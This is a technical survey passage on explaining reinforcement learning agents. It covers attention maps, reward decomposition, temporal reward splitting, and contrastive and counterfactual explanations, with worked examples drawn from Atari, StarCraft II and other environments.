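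An attention layer can weight stored keys instead of parts of the screen. In *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks*, Annasamy and Sycara (2018) gave their agent 20 keys for each action, each with a fixed Q-value between −25 and 25. The agent weights the keys by how closely they match the current screen, and the weighted average of their Q-values is the action's Q-value. If a key with a Q-value of 25 has a weight of 0.8 and a key with a Q-value of −5 has a weight of 0.2, the action's Q-value is 19. These weights account for the Q-value exactly, but they do not show what on the screen made it match a key.

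Annasamy and Sycara trained a second network to turn the keys back into pictures. The Ms. Pac-Man pictures contained yellow blobs in many places, which suggested that the agent had memorised positions of the player. But the pictures were weak evidence, because picking actions by comparing the screen with them matched the agent's choice only 31% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. The researchers' tests with the extra pellet and the upside-down ships were more convincing. In the pellet test, the weights showed that the agent was at first extremely confident in its usual moves, so its network had probably not registered the pellet.

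### The dispute over attention in text models

The debate over whether attention weights explain a decision is mostly about networks that classify text. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that weights that faithfully explain a decision should agree with other measures of importance, and that changing them should change the output. They mainly tested recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and carry information forward from earlier words.

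On film reviews, ranking the words by attention weight and by gradient gave an average agreement of 0.37, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The researchers then shuffled the weights among the words, which often barely changed the prediction. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that gave almost the same output. For one negative review, the original weights stressed the word "waste" and the alternative ones stressed "was", with the same prediction. A heat map of either set would look like an explanation. Changing the weights did change the output in some cases, such as hospital notes for patients with diabetes, where a few words revealed the diagnosis.

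In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network that computes them. The alternative weights came from a search run separately for each text, not from a trained network. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second possible explanation does not make the first one false.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's own tests gave mixed results. They trained networks with all the attention weights fixed at the same value, and on some tasks these did almost as well as the originals. On one set of news articles, the score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. They concluded that such tasks can't be used to settle the dispute, because the network doesn't need attention to do them. On other tasks the learned weights clearly carried information. A simple network that processed each word separately scored 0.753 at recognising diabetes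 when it used the original network's weights, and 0.404 when it used equal ones. But they also trained complete networks that made nearly the same predictions as the originals with very different weights. They advised caution to anyone looking for a single faithful explanation in the weights.

Several of these points also apply to agents. Jain and Wallace suspected that the problem arose because each position in a recurrent network can hold information about every word. In a simpler network that processed each word separately, agreement with the gradients on film reviews rose to about 0.65. Mott and colleagues' agent resembles the recurrent networks in that its vision network has a memory. Pham and Cangelosi's design is closer to the simpler network.

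The test with equal weights also carries over, and Nikulin and colleagues came close to running it. Their layer multiplies the features of each region by its weight, so with equal weights their agent would be practically the same as the standard network. In Breakout, the standard network scored 618 and the coarse-map agent scored 624. Breakout evidently doesn't require attention, which weakens any explanation of the agent's play based on its attention weights. The evidence for the agent by Mott and colleagues is stronger. When they trained it with fixed queries, which could not depend on its memory, its median score on seven games fell from 541% to 275% of the human level. (Seaquest was an exception, where fixed queries did far better.)

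Other points apply less well to agents. A yes-or-no classifier reduces a whole text to one number, so it is easy to find different weights that give the same answer. An agent has up to 18 outputs, which makes such weights harder to find, although on a clear road many different weightings would still produce an equally good move. Changing the weights also affects the agent's memory and the next screen, so the effect may appear only several moves later. Tests on agents therefore need to run over whole games, as the test that removed small weights did.

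*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questions why anyone who wants a faithful ranking of inputs would use attention when saliency methods exist for that purpose. This objection is weaker than it sounds for Atari agents, because some saliency methods do badly in tests.

### Recent work on robots and networks

Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights and got the same output. Attention weights can also stay nearly the same when the network's calculation changes. *STAR* (2026) presents a method for steering a robot by altering the internal state of its transformer, a type of network built largely from attention layers. In the three late layers shown, the attention maps looked much the same with and without the alteration, so someone viewing them would not have noticed the change. The share of attention on the object in the robot's task also stayed close to its original level.

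Another approach is to make faithfulness part of the design. *Interpretable Attention-Based Multi-Agent PPO for Latency Spike Resolution in 6G RAN Slicing* (2026) describes a group of agents that manage a mobile phone network. It scores their explainability partly by how sharply the attention is focused and how stable it is between similar states. The largest part of the score, 40%, is for "faithfulness", which the paper defines as the correlation between the attention weights and the gradient of the phone network's total utility. But that gradient shows which inputs affect the phone network's performance, and an agent could base its action on something else. Jain and Wallace also warn against treating gradients as the ground truth. If designers train the agents to score well on this measure, it is no longer an independent check.

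### Comparison with human gaze

Some researchers compare an agent's maps with where people look. In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained a network to predict where a person would look on any screen, using eye-tracking data from expert players who played Atari games almost frame by frame. They compared its predictions with maps of PPO agents in six games. They call these maps "attention", but they made them with the blur method, not from attention weights.

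The average correlation between the agents' maps and the predicted gaze was 0.17 before training and 0.32 after. During training, this similarity rose and fell with the score, with an average correlation of 0.81. Nikulin and colleagues compared real attention weights with the same kind of gaze data, and no design was clearly better than the others. They write that all their models did better than random, but their sharp-map agent scored 0.419 in Space Invaders on a measure where chance is 0.5.

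Comparing an agent's attention map with human gaze tests whether the map is bright where a person would expect. It doesn't test whether the agent uses what is there. The untrained agents' maps already resembled human gaze to some degree. In Ms. Pac-Man, the maps of trained agents were more human-like than usual just before the agent lost a life. In one example, the map highlighted the ghost that the agent was about to run into. Guo and colleagues point out that human gaze is also an incomplete record of what people use, since people can keep objects in memory without looking at them.

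A faithful map can score worse when compared with human gaze. Guo and colleagues trained agents with different discount factors, which determine how heavily agents weigh future rewards. In Breakout, the maps of agents with a factor of 0.9 were brightest at the ball and closely resembled human gaze. With a factor of 0.9999, the maps were brightest at the number of lives left, which people rarely look at. If those agents did depend on the number of lives, a more human-like map would have been wrong.

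## Splitting the agent's expected reward into named parts

Reward decomposition splits the agent's Q-value into named parts, such as damage to the enemy or own losses, and shows each part as a bar. A planner who asks why a unit attacked usually wants to know what the agent expected to gain and lose by attacking, and the bars show this. Saliency and attention maps instead mark places on the screen.

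*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) classes reward decomposition as intrinsic because the agent learns a separate estimate for each part of the reward during training. Only the step of displaying those estimates as bars is post-hoc.

### From a sum of rewards to a sum of Q-values

Many reward functions are already sums. OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 agent, trained on a total of more than ten quantities, including kills, deaths and net worth. An ordinary agent receives only the total, whereas reward decomposition passes on each quantity separately. If $C$ is the set of reward types and $R_c$ is the reward of type $c$, then

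$$R(s,a) = \sum_{c \in C} R_c(s,a)$$

The expectation of a sum equals the sum of the expectations, so the Q-value under a policy $\pi$ splits in the same way:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t \sum_{c} R_c(s_t,a_t)\Bigr] = \sum_{c} \mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t R_c(s_t,a_t)\Bigr] = \sum_{c} Q_c^\pi(s,a)$$

Each component $Q_c^\pi$ estimates how much reward of type $c$ the agent will receive if it takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$. The agent still picks the action with the highest total across components. *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition* (Erwig, Fern and colleagues, 2018) applies this method to a small game where the total combines the reward for each fruit with a penalty for lightning.

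Here is an invented example, in which an agent commanding a unit can attack head-on or go around the flank:

| Action | Enemy damage | Own losses | Harm to allies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | +60 | −20 | −5 | 35 |
| Flank | +40 | −5 | −10 | 25 |
| Difference | +20 | −15 | +5 | +10 |

The agent attacks because attacking has the higher total, 35 against 25. A reader who saw only these totals would not know that the unit loses four times as much by attacking.

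### One policy for every part

The derivation works only if the policy $\pi$ is the same in every term, and some learning algorithms break this condition. They all adjust each component towards

$$r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s', a')$$

which has the same form as a DQN's training target but counts only rewards of type $c$. They differ in which next action $a'$ they assume. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, compare three of them.

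For example, after the attack the agent might have a choice between pressing on, for +50 in enemy damage and −60 in own losses, and withdrawing, for 0 in both. Pressing on totals −10, so the agent will withdraw. The table shows what each algorithm would pass back to the earlier decision, before discounting. The values for decomposed SARSA are for an agent that makes one training move in ten at random and presses on in half of those random moves.

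| Algorithm | Next action it assumes | Enemy damage | Own losses | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposed Q-learning (drQ) | The best one in total | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA) | The best one for each part separately | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Decomposed SARSA | The one taken in training, including random ones | 2.5 | −3 | −0.5 |

HRA computes its damage component as if the agent will press on and its losses component as if the agent will withdraw. The agent can't do both, so the sum of 50 describes a future that can't happen. HRA's designers wanted faster learning rather than explanations, and HRA can work well for that. Decomposed SARSA uses a single policy, but it is the partly random one the agent follows during training.

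Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that drQ converges to the best policy and to the correct value of every component. The proof covers agents that store a separate value for each state and action in a table, but not neural networks, so they tested those in Cliffworld, a grid with gold, treasure, a monster and cliffs. The grid is small enough to calculate the correct components exactly. The network versions of drQ and decomposed SARSA learned components that were almost exactly right, whereas HRA's errors were large.

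HRA's agent also played badly. In the cell just below the treasure, it kept walking into a wall until the game ended instead of stepping up. The bars showed extra expected gold for every move except the step up, which would have ended the game. The gold component was calculated as if the agent would fetch the gold next, and the treasure component as if it would still take the treasure. The bars therefore explained the agent's behaviour correctly, since it did choose by their sum, but they wrongly predicted the rewards it would collect. Septon and colleagues trained their driving and Pac-Man agents with HRA's learning method, so the bars for those agents may have the same fault.

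### Difference bars and minimal explanations

To explain why an agent prefers action $a_1$ to action $a_2$, Juozapaitis and colleagues subtract the components of one from those of the other:

$$\Delta_c(s,a_1,a_2) = Q_c(s,a_1) - Q_c(s,a_2)$$

They call the result a reward difference explanation. In the battle example, it is the last row of the table (+20, −15 and +5). Subtracting matters because the tallest bar may have no effect on the choice. If holding a nearby base were worth +500 whichever way the unit moved, its bar would be the tallest, but the difference would be zero. The state-value cancels out in the same way, leaving only the advantage of one action over the other.

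Subtraction needs two specific actions to compare, but a robot that can set its motors to any strength has infinitely many. In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) instead leave out one component at a time and measure how much this changes the direction in which training would push the action. They call the size of this change the component's influence. In one run of a simulated walking robot, the reward for moving forward had more influence than the penalty for falling, except at the edge of a pit and when the robot could no longer move forward.

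With ten or more reward types, even the differences are hard to take in. A minimal sufficient explanation keeps only the ones needed to justify the preference. The calculation first adds up everything that counts against the chosen action:

$$d = \sum_{c:\,\Delta_c<0} |\Delta_c|$$

It then finds the smallest set of advantages that add up to more than $d$. Juozapaitis and colleagues call this set MSX⁺. In the battle example, $d$ is 15 and enemy damage alone contributes 20, so the set contains only enemy damage.

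A second set, MSX⁻, lists the disadvantages that make every reason in MSX⁺ necessary. It is the smallest set of disadvantages that outweighs $v$, the sum of the reasons in MSX⁺ after the smallest one is removed. Here MSX⁺ has only one reason, so $v$ is 0 and the agent's own losses are enough to outweigh it. The full explanation is that 20 points of extra enemy damage outweigh 15 points of extra losses.

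The role of MSX⁻ is clearer with more reward types. Suppose the differences are +20, +12, +5, −15, −10 and −3. The disadvantages total 28, so MSX⁺ must include both +20 and +12 to exceed them. Without the +12, the remaining 20 would be less than the combined 25 from −15 and −10, so those two form MSX⁻. The explanation leaves out +5 and −3.

A minimal explanation can leave out something the reader cares about. In the battle example, it doesn't mention allies because the difference in expected harm to them favours the attack, even though the agent still expects the attack to harm them. A commander who has to answer for harm to allies would need to see all the bars.

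### Faithful to the choice, but sometimes wrong about the world

An agent that picks the action with the highest total compares these same numbers, so the bars must show the comparison accurately. Unlike saliency maps, they also allow exact predictions. If the agent's own losses counted double, the attack would score 15 and the flank 20, so the agent would go around the flank.

The prediction covers only the current move, however, because each component assumes that the agent will keep following its old policy afterwards. MacGlashan and colleagues warn that the bars do not show how an agent retrained with new weights would behave. The link between the bars and the choice is also weaker in some actor-critic agents, where a separate output picks the action and is trained on the rewards the agent actually received.

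An explanation can faithfully show why the agent chose an action even when the agent's reward estimates are inaccurate. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) built a simple strategy game for *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, in which the agent must attack one of four quadrants of the map each turn. The game had six reward types, for damaging and for destroying enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities. After 30,000 training games, the agent appeared never to attack a friendly unit unless it had no other option. Yet the bars showing its expected rewards often included heavy penalties for harming friends, even when it was attacking an enemy.

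Anderson and colleagues traced this to decomposed SARSA. During training, the agent sometimes attacked at random and hit friendly units, and its estimates included the penalty for hitting them again. After training, the random attacks stopped, but the estimates stayed the same.

As a rough estimate, if one move in ten is random, half of the targets are friendly and hitting a friendly one loses 100 points, random moves lose an average of 5 points each turn. With the discount factor of 0.9 that Anderson and colleagues used, those future losses add up to about 45 points in a long game, none of which the finished agent would lose.

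This false penalty can change the agent's choice because it isn't the same for every action. The agent's own death ends the penalties, so an action that keeps it alive longer looks worse than it should. Anderson and colleagues describe the agent as paranoid about extending its life too much. All eight participants in their study who noticed this had seen the bars. Such an agent might choose a riskier attack partly to avoid harming its allies later. That explanation would match the values the agent used to choose, but the danger to the allies would be an artefact of training.

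Decomposition makes some errors easier to catch because they are invisible in the total. In Lunar Lander, where an agent has to land a small spacecraft, Juozapaitis and colleagues found that the HRA agent had large positive estimates for components that could only be penalties. They traced the error to Adam, the standard program that adjusts the network's weights, which can produce small positive values early in training that later updates amplify. MacGlashan and colleagues saw their own agent's estimate of the crash penalty drift above and below zero, and fixed this by forcing the estimate to stay negative.

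They also compared the estimate for each component with the reward that followed. The estimates were mostly good, but the one for the landing bonus stayed flat at the end of the game. The simulator pays the bonus many steps after touchdown, and nothing the agent could observe changed during the wait. When they added an input showing how long the craft had been still, the estimate improved.

This kind of check covers only the actions an agent takes. Checking the bars for the flank would require making the agent flank and then play on as usual, which is easy in a simulator but usually impossible in the field.

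### Choosing the parts

The bars show only the reward components that the designer chose. Septon and colleagues gave their driving agents three: changing lanes, speeding up and keeping to the right-hand lane. The agents also lost 3 points for crashing, which ended the game, but crashes had no bar. A viewer therefore can't tell how much a car ahead influenced a decision to change lanes.

The name of a component can also mislead. Lunar Lander has shaping rewards, which designers add to guide learning, for example for slowing down or getting closer to the landing pad. Juozapaitis and colleagues expected avoiding a crash to matter most near the pad, but the shaping rewards for speed and distance decided whether the agent fired its main engine there. Although the designers meant those rewards to help the craft land safely, the agent was pursuing low speed and a short distance for their own sake,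 and the bars showed this accurately.

The bars are useful even when the reward values are known, because an agent's priorities also depend on how often each reward is available. In the Pac-Man game used by Septon and colleagues, a normal pill is worth 1 point, a power pill 5, and a ghost from 20 to 160. An agent with no extra weight on any of them still concentrated on normal pills, because the maze has so many.

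Rewards for winning or losing do not split naturally into parts such as king safety and material, because a chess program usually gets a single reward at the end of the game. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025) show in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* that a designer can always split a reward by the event that produced it. In Space Invaders, this would separate points for the bonus ship from points for ordinary invaders without changing what the agent is trying to maximise. In a war game, it could separate victories by capturing the headquarters from victories on time. The split would not include a part for secure supply lines unless the designer added a reward for them, and that would train a different agent.

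The bars also do not show which features of the situation led to each estimate. A bar of +60 for enemy damage could depend on the enemy's low health, its position or something irrelevant. Anderson and colleagues made a separate saliency map for each bar by changing the properties of whole objects, such as turning a friend into an enemy or altering its health by 30%. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tries to learn which factors in the state are enough to predict each type of reward. Both kinds of explanation need their own tests, because we cannot tell what caused each bar from the fact that the bars add up to the agent's total estimate.

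### Splitting the reward by time

A Q-value also hides when the rewards will arrive. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, give the example of a drone that can fly down a path with four coins worth 1 point each or up a path to a chest worth 4. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are 3.52 and 3.26. Split by time step, they are:

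| Path | Now | 1 step on | 2 steps on | 3 steps on | 4 steps on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down (coins) | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Up (chest) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 |

Both paths are worth 4 points before discounting, so the drone prefers the coins only because they come sooner.

Towers and colleagues added this split to finished Atari agents by retraining them with one output for the reward expected at each of the next 40 steps and one for all later reward. In a trial with 25 steps, the retrained agents scored 399 in Breakout, 1,444 in Space Invaders and 2,756 in Ms. Pac-Man, slightly more than the originals. In Seaquest, the forecasts showed a reward arriving slightly sooner if the agent fired than if it did nothing, then converged, so the choice hardly mattered in the long run. Because retraining produces a new agent, the forecasts are faithful to that agent's choices but are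 only indirect evidence about the original agent.

Ruggeri and colleagues leave the agent unchanged and train separate predictors of future events. Their agent drives a taxi that uses fuel and sometimes gets stuck in traffic. With 10 units of fuel, the predictors predicted that it would pick up the passenger after 4 or 5 steps and finish after about 10. With 9 units, they predicted that it would refuel first and reach the passenger only after about 18 steps. In another state, the agent's preferred move had a probability of about 0.5 of running out of fuel at one step, a risk that the Q-value alone would not have revealed.

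The agent doesn't use these predictors to make its decisions, so the explanations are no longer guaranteed to be faithful, and the predictors' accuracy has to be measured. Ruggeri and colleagues compared the predictions with exact probabilities, found typical errors of less than 2.5 percentage points, and concluded that the explanations are trustworthy. But the largest errors were 12 to 28 points for the actions the agent chose and 21 to 78 points for those it rejected. Comparing a chosen action with a rejected one relies on the predictions for both, so an individual explanation could be badly wrong.

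### Applications since 2024

*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removes the need to plan the split before training. A language model rewrites the reward function's code so that it returns each part separately. A simulator then runs the agent's policy forward from the chosen action and records how much of each part the agent receives and when. The paper tests this on an agent that controls two pumps to keep water at set levels in a system of four connected tanks.

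The bars in *TalkToAgent* show what happens in the simulator instead of what the agent expected. For the strategy-game agent of Anderson and colleagues, this method would have shown almost no harm to friends. That forecast would have been more accurate, but it would have hidden the false penalty that could affect the agent's choices. A planner would want both the simulated and the expected values, because a large gap between them means the agent is acting on a mistaken estimate.

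Researchers have also applied reward decomposition to communications and air combat. *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Extended Reality Codec Adaptation* (2024) uses difference bars and minimal explanations for agents that adjust video coding for virtual and augmented reality. *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026), a survey, calls the method promising.

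Some work uses the term "reward decomposition" more loosely. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* lists it among its methods of analysis, but gives only a table of rewards, such as −200 for the no-fly zone and up to 200 for reaching the target, and elsewhere describes decomposition as a planned addition. From the table, a controller would know what the designers rewarded but not how much of each reward the agent expected from a particular turn.

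## Explaining why one action was chosen over another

The reward difference bars in the battle example show why the agent attacked head-on instead of going around the flank. This is a contrastive explanation, which explains why an agent chose one action over another. A planner might also want a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have made the unit go around the flank, such as the enemy having two more tanks.

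A contrastive explanation keeps the state $s$ fixed and compares two actions, $a$ and $b$. A counterfactual explanation keeps the policy $\pi$ fixed and gives a similar state $s'$ in which $\pi(s') = b$. Neither can replace the other, since the bars show what the agent expected to gain by attacking and the counterfactual shows how many tanks it would take to change the choice. Many papers call both kinds counterfactual, since a contrastive explanation also involves an action that was not taken.

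People who ask why an action was chosen often leave the alternative unstated. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) quotes the psychologist Denis Hilton's point that every why-question contains an implicit "rather than". Someone who asks why a vehicle took road A usually means "rather than another route", and a good answer might be that road A saved time. If the person meant "rather than staying at the depot", that answer would be irrelevant.

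### Simulating the user's alternative

One way to answer a contrastive question is to try out the alternative in a simulator. Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, describe this for an agent that crosses a grid to reach a goal while avoiding traps, a forest and a monster. A user might ask why the agent goes up and then right, instead of going right until it reaches a wall and then up. The procedure has four steps:

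1. Add a bonus to the Q-values of the actions the user asked about, which produces a second policy.
2. Run both policies forward from the current state in a model of the environment.
3. Use classifiers to translate the simulated states and actions into named conditions and outcomes, such as "next to the monster" or "in a trap".
4. Report the outcomes that occur under the agent's own policy but not under the alternative.

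The first step is a sum:

$$Q_f(s,a) = Q_t(s,a) + Q_I(s,a)$$

Here $Q_t$ is what the agent learned and $Q_I$ is the bonus. The Enduro driver had Q-values of 8 for steering left and 6 for steering right, so any bonus above 2 makes it steer right. (The paper's formula for the underlying reward subtracts the learned action's reward from the alternative's, which would make the bonus negative whenever the alternative earns less. The order is presumably reversed by mistake.) The bonus is also proportional to $e^{-(d/\sigma)^2}$, where $d$ is the distance from the current state. It falls to 37% of its full size at a distance of $\sigma$ and to less than 2% at $2\sigma$, so the second policy gradually returns to the agent's usual behaviour.

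Van der Waa and colleagues give the agent a bonus for following the user's route instead of forcing it to, so that it can deviate where that earns more. But the agent may then follow a different plan from the one the user had in mind. If a commander asks why a unit did not take the river road, and the simulated unit leaves the road after three steps, the commander learns little about the road from its losses.

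The simulator is another source of error. When the rules of the environment are not available, the method learns a model of them. Each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction, so mistakes can build up. When outcomes are random, the simplest version follows only the most probable result of each move. If every move has a 10% chance of going wrong, the simulated path will never include a failure, although the chance of at least one failure over ten moves is 65%. Van der Waa and colleagues only surveyed which kinds of explanation people preferred and did not measure the accuracy of their explanations.

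### Reading reasons from a causal graph

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) uses a causal graph instead of a full simulator. Its main example is a simplified version of StarCraft II with four actions and nine variables, including the numbers of supply depots, barracks and destroyed enemy units. A person first draws an arrow from each variable to the ones it affects and labels the arrow with an action. For example, the numbers of depots and barracks affect the size of the army when the agent trains new units. Regression is then used to fit the equations that the arrows represent to the agent's stored experience.

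The program answers "why this action?" by following the arrows from the action to the variables that bring reward. For "why not that one?", it also follows the arrows from the alternative and reports where the two chains differ. In the paper's example, the agent builds a supply depot and the user asks why it did not build barracks. The agent has one depot, and the equations give three as the best number at that point. The program's explanation is that a depot is more desirable because the agent needs more depots to reach its goal of destroying more enemy units and buildings.

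Building barracks leads to the same goal, so the goal cannot explain the choice. The answer depends entirely on the figure of three, which comes from the fitted equations and may correspond to nothing in the agent's network. The graph describes how the game works, so it would look much the same for two agents that play very differently. Answers also cannot include an arrow that the designer left out. StarCraft players often block an entrance to their base with depots. If the agent had learned to do this but the graph had no arrow for it, the answer would still attribute the depot to the size of the army.

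Madumal and colleagues tested whether the equations could predict the agent's next action. Their program compares each variable with its predicted value, finds the variable with the largest gap, and picks the action linked to it. They tried three kinds of regression, and the table gives the best result for each task.

| Task | Actions available | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II, simplified | 4 | 94.7% |
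| CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) | 2 | 86.0% |
| Taxi | 6 | 74.2% |
| Lunar Lander | 4 | 72.1% |
| Mountain Car (driving out of a valley) | 3 | 69.7% |
| BipedalWalker (a walking robot) | 4, continuous | 56.9% |

Madumal and colleagues attribute the StarCraft result to the game's clear causal structure and the BipedalWalker result to its continuous actions, which their method cannot handle accurately. The paper gives no score for always guessing the agent's most common action, so it is hard to tell how much of the 94.7% comes from the graph. A graph can also predict correctly that an agent will build a depot but give the wrong reason, for example if the agent built it to block an entrance. Madumal and colleagues acknowledge that having to supply the graph in advance is a weakness, but they argue that people can easily specify the directions of the arrows and check them against data.

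### Making the agent choose by its own predictions

In *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, Lin, Lam and Fern (2020) object that simulated consequences like those of van der Waa and colleagues are not tied to the calculation that produced the agent's preference. A simulation may correctly show that the chosen route avoids the monster, even though the route had the higher Q-value because of the forest. They therefore build an agent that has to choose actions using the same quantities that appear in its explanations.

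The designer first names features of the future that matter to people, such as damage to each base. One network predicts how much of each feature will accumulate if the agent takes action $a$ and then plays as usual. A second network, the combining function $\hat C$, turns those predictions into a Q-value:

$$\hat Q(s,a) = \hat C\bigl(\hat Q_F(s,a)\bigr)$$

where $\hat Q_F$ is the list of predictions. Reward decomposition is the special case in which the features are parts of the reward and the combining function adds them up. As with reward decomposition, the designer has to build this in before training.

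The predictions are about the agent's own future play, which depends on those predictions. Lin and colleagues proved that a version with tables instead of networks still converges to the best policy and to nearly correct predictions, provided the features carry enough information and certain training conditions hold. In the network version, training uses errors in the Q-value to adjust only the combining function, and errors in the predictions to adjust only the prediction network. Without this separation, training could make a number labelled "damage to the top base" encode something else, and explanations that used it would be unfaithful.

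Lin and colleagues call a contrastive explanation sound if its parts add up to the whole preference:

$$\hat Q(s,a) - \hat Q(s,b) = \sum_i \theta_i\,\Delta_i$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the difference between the two actions in prediction $i$, and $\theta_i$ is its weight. When the combining function is not a simple weighted sum, they calculate the weights with integrated gradients. This method moves in a straight line from the predictions for $b$, written $x_b$, to those for $a$, written $x_a$, and averages the slope of the combining function along the way:

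$$\theta_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial \hat C\bigl(x_b + \alpha(x_a - x_b)\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Suppose the combining function multiplies the number of units that reach the enemy base by the damage each one does. Under action $a$, 3 units reach the base and each does 4 points of damage, for a value of 12. Under action $b$, 1 unit reaches the base and does 2 points, for a value of 2. The weights are 3 for the number of units and 2 for the damage, so the two extra units account for 6 of the 10 points of difference, and the two extra points of damage per unit account for the other 4.

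Soundness guarantees only that the shares add up to the correct total. Changing the number of units first and the damage second would give shares of 4 and 6, which also add up to 10. A sound explanation therefore may not show which feature mattered more.

Lin and colleagues' most demanding test was Tug of War, a game built in StarCraft II. Every 30 seconds, each player buys buildings that send soldiers down one of two lanes, and the first to destroy an enemy base wins. One agent used 17 features: the damage to each of the four bases by each of three unit types, and five ways the game could end. It won nearly all its games against the opponent it trained with. A network of the same shape consistently failed to learn when it was not trained to predict the features. Lin and colleagues also compared the agent's predictions with simulated play and found small errors by the end of training, although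 they report the errors only as curves.

In one game, enemy units called Immortals threatened the agent's top base, and the agent bought units for the top lane. The explanation attributed this choice mainly to the predicted damage to that base, which was almost zero with this purchase but 80% of the base's health if the agent bought for the bottom lane instead. In another game, against an unfamiliar opponent, the agent bought only one building for the bottom lane during a large attack there and lost. The explanation showed that the agent predicted a bigger purchase would protect the bottom base, but that the damage it predicted it would do later in the top lane outweighed this benefit. Lin and colleagues think the agent chose this way because it had never lost to such an attack in training.

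The second explanation is more useful because it shows a bad decision and the mistaken expectation behind it. It also shows a limit of the accuracy test. The test states came from the agent's own play, so small errors on those states did not guarantee good judgement against an unfamiliar opponent.

### Generating a screen that changes the action

Instead of comparing actions, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, answer the counterfactual question with a picture. Given an Atari screen and an action the agent did not take, their program draws a similar screen on which the agent is supposed to take it. It works as follows:

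1. An encoder compresses the screen into 16 numbers. A rival network tries to guess the agent's action from them, and training pushes the encoder to make this impossible. The numbers should then describe the scene without whatever decided the action.
2. A generator learns to redraw the screen from those 16 numbers and the agent's action probabilities.
3. To explain a particular move, the program looks for a small change to the agent's internal state that makes the other action more probable.
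4. The generator draws the screen again with the new action probabilities.

In one Space Invaders example, the agent moves left and shoots. It is supposed to move right in the generated screen, which has one fewer enemy. In a Q\*bert example, the character would jump up and to the left if it had already visited the square on the upper right.

Thirty people rated how real the screens looked on a scale from 1 to 6. The generated screens averaged 4.00 and real ones 4.97. Some generated screens had obvious faults. One from Seaquest contained two submarines, although no training screen did. Small objects such as shots sometimes vanished, because they cover so few pixels that leaving them out hardly affects the training error. Olson and colleagues point out that this could matter in a game like Pong, where the smallest object is the ball.

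A realistic screen is still a false explanation if the agent does not take the promised action when shown it. Olson and colleagues decided against measuring this because an agent may also react strongly to obviously fake pictures. That is a good reason not to rely on this measure alone, but a screen that fails the test cannot be a correct counterfactual. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) reports the test for Olson and colleagues' method and for a new method it introduces. The table shows how often the agent took the promised action.

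| Agent | Olson and colleagues | Huber and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, ordinary rewards | 28% | 59% |
| Pac-Man, rewarded only for power pills | 20% | 49% |
| Pac-Man, rewarded for staying alive | 20% | 46% |
| Space Invaders, normal | 18% | 70% |
| Space Invaders, unable to see its own ship | 17% | 53% |

With the older method, at least seven out of ten explanations were false, probably because the generator was trained without checking how the agent responds to the finished picture.

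The newer method borrows a technique that turns horses in photographs into zebras. It treats screens on which the agent goes left as one kind of picture and screens on which it goes right as another, and learns to turn one kind into the other while changing as little as possible. During training, a second network predicts which action the agent would take on a generated screen. This network only approximates the agent, so the generator can produce a screen for which the network predicts "right" but the agent does not go right.

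Some failures may come from the test itself. The agents normally see the last four frames, but both methods generate only one, so Huber and colleagues gave the agent four copies of it, in which nothing appears to move. A simple precaution would be to run the agent on every generated screen and discard those that fail. This would add little time because the newer method takes about a hundredth of a second per screen. It would still be necessary to check that the game could produce the remaining screens.

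Olson and colleagues also searched 25 million real frames for the one most similar to the original frame among those where the agent had acted differently. Many of the results looked nothing like the original, with extra enemies or a newly restarted game, so a viewer could not tell which of the many differences had changed the action.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) uses a backward model, which starts from the action the user wanted and generates an earlier state that would have led the agent to take it. This suits users who cannot retrain the agent but may be able to change its surroundings. The backward model is learned, so it needs the same two checks.

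### Choosing among true explanations

Even if a method never produced a false counterfactual, there would usually be many true ones to choose from. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem in Charles River Analytics' work for DARPA. Users want explanations in terms such as a unit's health, but a network's input may be pixels, so the team trained a separate causal model to predict the agent's actions from conditions that people understand. This model only approximates the agent, and the paper does not give its accuracy. The team searched the model for changes to these conditions that would alter a decision, and almost always found many. A large change to one condition could alter the decision, and so could smaller changes to several.

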